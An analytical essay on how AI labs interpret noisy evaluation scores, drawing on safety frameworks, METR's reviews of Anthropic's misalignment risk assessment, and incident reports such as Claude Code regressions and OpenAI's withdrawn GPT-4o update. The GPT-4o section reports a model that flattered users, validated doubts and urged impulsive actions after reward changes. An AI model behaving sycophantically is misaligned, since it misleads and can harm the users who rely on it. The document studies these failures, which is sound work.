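Several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that models with those capabilities need. The frameworks often define their thresholds in words rather than as failure rates, so a lab has to judge whether its test results mean a model has crossed one.

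Labs have sometimes acted before they were sure a model was dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stronger safeguards because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological and similar weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Both labs put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, which is the right approach when missing a real danger would do much more harm than a false alarm.

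A framework that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold does the reverse. The news site gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias such decisions towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels as a remedy. Reading "no signal" as "acceptable" is an error here, because the tests may be too weak to produce a signal.

Anthropic has since moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the company's safety testing of Claude Mythos Preview, the policy it adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on overall risk assessments, which it publishes regularly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the policy since the previous risk report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. According to Mowshowitz, the report's argument about misalignment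 (models acting against their developers' intentions) pointed to a "very low" risk, but the company rated the risk "low" because it was uncertain. Raising the rating to account for uncertainty is sensible, but outsiders can't easily check whether one step on a verbal scale is enough.

An overall assessment can use evidence that a threshold ignores, but it still depends on tests that can detect danger. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model did so well that the tasks could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. According to Axios, Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment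 of a stronger internal model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

In October, METR staff examined the August report's case on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

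How much a "low" risk finding should lower concern depends on how often the assessment misses a high risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the assessment finds "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If it also finds "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" finding reduces the 10% chance only to 8.6%. If it finds "low" only 5% of the time when the risk is high, the same finding reduces the chance to 0.6%. Repeating the assessment would not help if it missed the same things each time.

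Nobody yet knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A lab could learn something by training a model to misbehave and checking whether staff who haven't been told which model it is can identify it, although real misalignment might look different.

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. An early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low, so a lab that misses one loses time to prepare even if the current model does no harm.

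## What the public record shows of how labs respond to scores

The leading AI labs do not publish logs of their decisions between training runs, or of the scores behind them, so outsiders cannot count how often the labs tamper. The public evidence is mainly accounts that companies write after something goes wrong with a product, and technical reports in which developers explain how they chose their data and tests.

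The first kind mostly concerns products in use. A product such as a coding assistant combines a model with default settings, a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation) and the software that runs them. A company can change any of these within days, and both making a mistake and correcting it cost much less than a new training run.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

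Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to three changes.

Anthropic made the first change on 4 March. Users can choose how much the model reasons before it acts, and at the high setting it sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its own evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind a loss that its evaluations had already shown, so noise doesn't explain the mistake.

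The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead it deleted the reasoning on every later turn, so the model kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automatic test and the staff's own use of the product all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from engineers who were trying to reproduce the complaints. The engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. The bug was a special cause in Deming's sense, a real change that Anthropic missed for about two weeks.

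The third change was a system prompt instruction that Anthropic added while preparing to release Opus 4.7, a wordy model. It limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Evaluations showed no drop in performance over several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic shipped the instruction on 16 April. Engineers investigating the complaints then removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic immediately removed the instruction in its 20 April release.

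The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had started investigating complaints in early March, but at first it found them hard to distinguish from "normal variation in user feedback", and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the problems.

Complaints are a poor way to detect a fault that affects few people. Suppose a product normally draws 100 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 10. A fault that doubles complaints from a tenth of users adds only ten a day, so a control chart with the usual limits would take more than a month, on average, to signal it.

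### Whether the last reversal was a reaction to noise

Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3% drop and doesn't say how many evaluations it ran. It also doesn't say whether the drop was three percentage points or 3% of the earlier score. If it was three points, the table shows how often chance alone would produce such a drop in at least one of 20 evaluations, assuming that the instruction had no effect and all the errors were independent.

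| Standard error of each measured change | Three-point drop on at least one evaluation, for one given model | Three-point drop on the same evaluation for both models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3% | less than 0.01% |
| 1.5 points | 37% | 1% |
| 2 points | 75% | 9% |
| 3 points | 97% | 40% |

The drop in both models is therefore strong evidence if the evaluation was fairly precise, and weak evidence if it was small and noisy. Testing many lines of the prompt also makes it more likely that at least one will show such a drop by chance. With ten lines and a standard error of 1.5 points, the figure in the last column rises from 1% to about 10%. The two models' errors may also have been correlated. If the evaluation happened to include unusually many tasks that need long answers, both models would do worse on it even if the instruction did little harm elsewhere.

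On the other hand, Anthropic had reason to expect a limit on words to cause some loss in performance. It writes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes the model smarter on hard problems, so the limit was a more plausible cause than a line picked at random.

Reversing the change also required no retraining; Anthropic only had to delete an instruction and accept somewhat longer answers. Suppose instructions of this kind change a score by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each model's measured change has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the true effect is the same for both models, the shrinkage formula gives an expected loss of about 1.4 points for the measured three-point drop. Removing the instruction was right unless shorter answers were worth more than that loss. The expected loss for coding in general would be smaller, since Anthropic mentions a drop on only one evaluation.

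Nobody outside Anthropic can rule out that the company reacted to noise, but its decision was reasonable either way. The decision also differed from what Deming's experimenter does under rule 2, because it restored an earlier version of the prompt. Adding a new instruction to write more, in the hope of recovering three points, would have been closer to tampering.

The weeks of clean tests before the release deserve as much suspicion as the later drop. If an instruction really lowers the score by three points on an evaluation with a standard error of 1.5, the loss will be significant at the 5% level only about half the time. An evaluation with no tasks that need a long explanation would not detect the loss at all.

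Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes more gradually when they might reduce intelligence. This should catch more real losses, but false alarms will add up across the evaluations, as they do across safety tests. Rerunning any evaluation that shows a loss, with fresh answers, would remove most false alarms before anyone deleted a useful instruction.

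Outsiders would have struggled to detect the drop. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. To be statistically significant, a change has to reach about 13.8 points over one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points over 350 tasks, or 2.3 points over 1,400. The length instruction was live for four days, or 200 tasks, which implies a threshold between six and seven points.

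### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic had also missed real changes the previous summer. The company's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September.

From 5 August, one fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent more of them to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% went to the wrong servers. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had a bad experience while others noticed nothing.

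An average score hides a fault like this. If the wrong servers gave good answers 50% of the time instead of 70%, and 0.8% of requests were affected, the overall rate would fall by 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that drop at two standard errors would take about 650,000 answers before the change and as many after it. Comparing the two types of server directly would take only about 100 answers from each to detect the 20-point gap at three standard errors.

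A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. A correction exposed the third. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word while a model was writing, and engineers added a workaround. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. This revealed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words. The workaround had hidden that fault for eight months, much as MacGregor said automatic control could hide a process's problems.

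Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that the "evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". Anthropic attributed this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes. It also acknowledged that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's load change. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. In *Model output quality* (2025), the incident page it updated at the time, Anthropic thanks users for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

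Less noise in the evaluations would have helped with only part of the problem. Repeating an evaluation can't reveal a routing fault if its requests don't pass through the faulty routing. Anthropic therefore promised to test continuously on the systems its customers use and to make its evaluations more sensitive.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a critic, Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic was relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests, which check that one piece of code gives the right output. A check with a known right answer has no question noise, so it can expose a small fault that an average score would hide. But the third fault came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. A unit test could have passed once and failed the next time, so engineers would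 have had to run it under many conditions.

Anthropic also acted once without any signal. It had confirmed the third fault on the model Haiku 3.5, and it rolled back the change on Sonnet 4 too, although it could not reproduce the fault there. Under Deming's rule, the engineers didn't need to wait for Sonnet 4's scores to fall, because they had identified a specific cause and had good reason to think it might affect both models.

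### Good scores for a worse model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that passed its tests but that OpenAI withdrew because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

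Testing one change at a time can't reveal an effect that appears only when changes are combined. Box's factory experiments tested combinations for this reason, but each added change doubles the number of combinations, so five changes would require 32 versions of the model. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy.

The evaluations OpenAI did run generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concern was tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI decided the users' response outweighed the testers' unease and finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the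 system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI missed a real change here, and noise had little to do with it. A larger A/B test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version. Anyone who chooses models by Chatbot Arena's votes has the same problem, because popularity is only part of quality.

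OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. That conclusion is easier to reach afterwards, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Suppose one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 23% chance of a serious fault. Spending a few days investigating it would be worthwhile, but cancelling it would usually be a mistake. OpenAI now says it will block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results are good, so it should expect to hold back some sound updates.

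### An investigation that found no large fault

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation by a team with no other duties. The team found no single large problem to explain a steady decline, and attributed the complaints to several smaller faults and to changes in how people used the product.

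The team ran evaluations on every recent version of the software, on two months of changes to the prompt, and with web search switched on. It found no regressions and left the changes in place. It also found two extra newline characters in the text the software sent to the model, but concluded after further analysis that they made no difference. This is the restraint Deming recommended, although Tibo gives no margins of error, so a reader can't tell how large a loss the tests could have missed.

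Two of the team's other actions are harder to classify. In one, OpenAI removed some older hardware after evaluations showed "slight performance issues" on it and a statistical model of which users kept using Codex gave this some support. The team may have selected on noise, because the lowest of several scores is usually low partly through bad luck. The statistical model makes luck less likely, but it searched many possible factors, including time of day and subscription type, so it could also have picked out the hardware by chance. If the hardware was sound, removing it reduced OpenAI's computing capacity but did not harm users.

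The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn on parts of the software for only some users, and planned to remove another 80. No score had linked a problem to any particular flag. Deming would probably have approved, because fewer configurations mean fewer sources of variation. But if Codex improved after so many simultaneous changes, nobody could tell which one had helped.

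The team found one bug through individual transcripts, after users reported answers that switched language in the middle of a sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so it would barely change an average score, but even one sentence that turns into Korean halfway through is strange enough to suggest a fault.

### A habit that grew from one release to the next

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in unrelated answers. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation of why it was slow to worry: "A single 'little goblin' in an answer could be harmless, even charming."

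A large rise in how often a model mentions goblins can be a reason to change its training recipe, even though a single mention is not. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. If a million answers normally contained 100 mentions, with a standard deviation of 10, a rise to 275 would be far outside the control limits.

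After goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found a first link to the cause. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and a reward signal used to train it had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in all others. This difference made the cause much easier to locate than an overall average would have.

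OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and a search of its training examples found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". A feedback loop in training had spread the habit beyond the personality where it began. This resembles rule 4 of the funnel experiment, in which each drop starts from where the last marble stopped, except that the reward had also pushed in one direction.

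OpenAI missed a real change over several releases. It then looked for the cause of the pattern instead of correcting individual answers, as Deming advised.

### How technical reports treat noise

Developers have known for years that small differences in scores may mean nothing. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gave 95% intervals that depended only on the score and the number of questions. For a model that scores 60% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the margin is 7.5 points either way. A reader who sees that margin is less likely to celebrate a three-point lead. But the intervals are calculated separately for each model, even though the models answered the same questions, so comparing them overstates the uncertainty in the difference. Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 15 points apart. Wang found that a paired comparison with many answers per question could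 detect a difference of two to four points on the same test, so a reader who waited for the intervals to separate would be less likely to react to noise but would miss real changes.

Some developers now reduce the noise before they make decisions. Besides dropping noisy tests, the *Olmo 3* team grouped tests that ranked models similarly and made decisions on the group averages. It left one programming test, CruxEval, out of its group's average because that test alone would have made the average too noisy. It also held back four tests until after it released the models, so that it could not fit its recipe to those tests.

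The same report comes closer than the others here to documenting how scores shaped a recipe. The team wanted to add specialised data late in training. To test a source, it typically trained a checkpoint on five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from that source and five billion from ordinary web pages, then compared the result with a run on web pages alone. It tested 25 sources of mathematical data in 80 of these small runs and kept five of the sources.

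Picking the best five of 25 by noisy scores can reward luck. If all 25 were equally good and each result had a standard error of 1 point, the top five would still score about 1.3 points above average. The reported gains in mathematics were much larger, from 8 to 18.5 points on one test, but they compare each model with itself before the extra training, so ordinary web text might have produced part of them. For general knowledge, the team kept sources that raised group averages by about two points, and luck could account for a larger share of a gain that size.

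To guard against this, the team combined promising sources in full-length trials of 100 billion tokens, so a source that had been lucky in its small run had to perform again in a larger one. The team also trained some of the resulting models further to check that the gains lasted, and went through five main rounds. This process is Deming's cycle of planning, doing, studying and acting, and it does not resemble the tampering he illustrated by moving a funnel after each marble.

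Two smaller projects chose their tests by measuring how scores changed during training. For a Hindi model, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) kept the six of ten tests whose scores were steady and rose with training. For Portuguese, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports similar measurements for nine tests. It lists FAQUAD NLI as noisy, but in its table that test has the highest signal-to-noise ratio of the nine, at 12.2. The problem with the test was that its scores had almost no relation to the amount of training, with a rank correlation of 0.03. The Hindi project defines the ratio as a test's average score divided by its standard deviation, so a test can have a high ratio because its score barely changes during training.

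Requiring scores to rise with training solves that problem, but it makes it harder for a team to notice what its training fails to improve. The Hindi project, for example, dropped TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. A flat or falling score on that test may mean that the test is too noisy to use, but it may also mean that the model isn't becoming more truthful.

Frontier labs also measure noise. Anthropic, for example, varied the memory and processing power available to coding agents. Such work shows that the people who read the scores understand the problem, but not what they do when they get a disappointing score shortly before a deadline.

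### Why missed changes are the best documented

Missing a real change is by far the best documented of the three errors. The Claude Code memory bug, the server faults, the sycophantic update and the goblins are all examples, and METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk concerns the same error. The clearest evidence of conditions for selecting on noise is the private testing of many variants on Chatbot Arena, which outside researchers revealed. The removal of the length instruction from Claude Code may be a case of adjusting on noise, and the removal of old hardware from Codex is possibly another. Neither removal changed a training recipe, and none of these accounts describes a lab changing one because of a single bad score.

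This is weak evidence that labs rarely tamper, because the three errors differ in how likely they are to become public. Customers notice faults that a company misses in its product, and they complain and expect an explanation. If a lab edits a recipe in response to noise, the next model is slightly better or worse than it would have been, but nobody outside the lab has the other version to compare it with, and the lab may not know either. A company also has more reason to publish an account of a fault it found and fixed than of a month spent chasing a difference that didn't exist. Some missed changes must also go unreported because nobody noticed them, but that doesn't help estimate how common tampering is.

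A lab could look for tampering in its own records. If a process is stable and a team corrects a fraction g of each miss, neighbouring results have a correlation of

−g/2,

because each correction carries part of the last error into the next result with its sign reversed. Full correction gives −0.5 and a gain of a quarter gives −0.125. Without any adjustment, the correlation would be zero. The method suits quantities that a lab tries to hold steady, such as the length of answers, because deliberate improvements would swamp the pattern in an ability score.

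With n runs, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n. Full correction would therefore be detectable at two standard errors after about 16 runs, and a gain of a quarter after about 256. A lab doing four large runs a year would need four years to detect the first and 64 to detect the second, though it could get an answer much sooner if it also kept records of its small trial runs.
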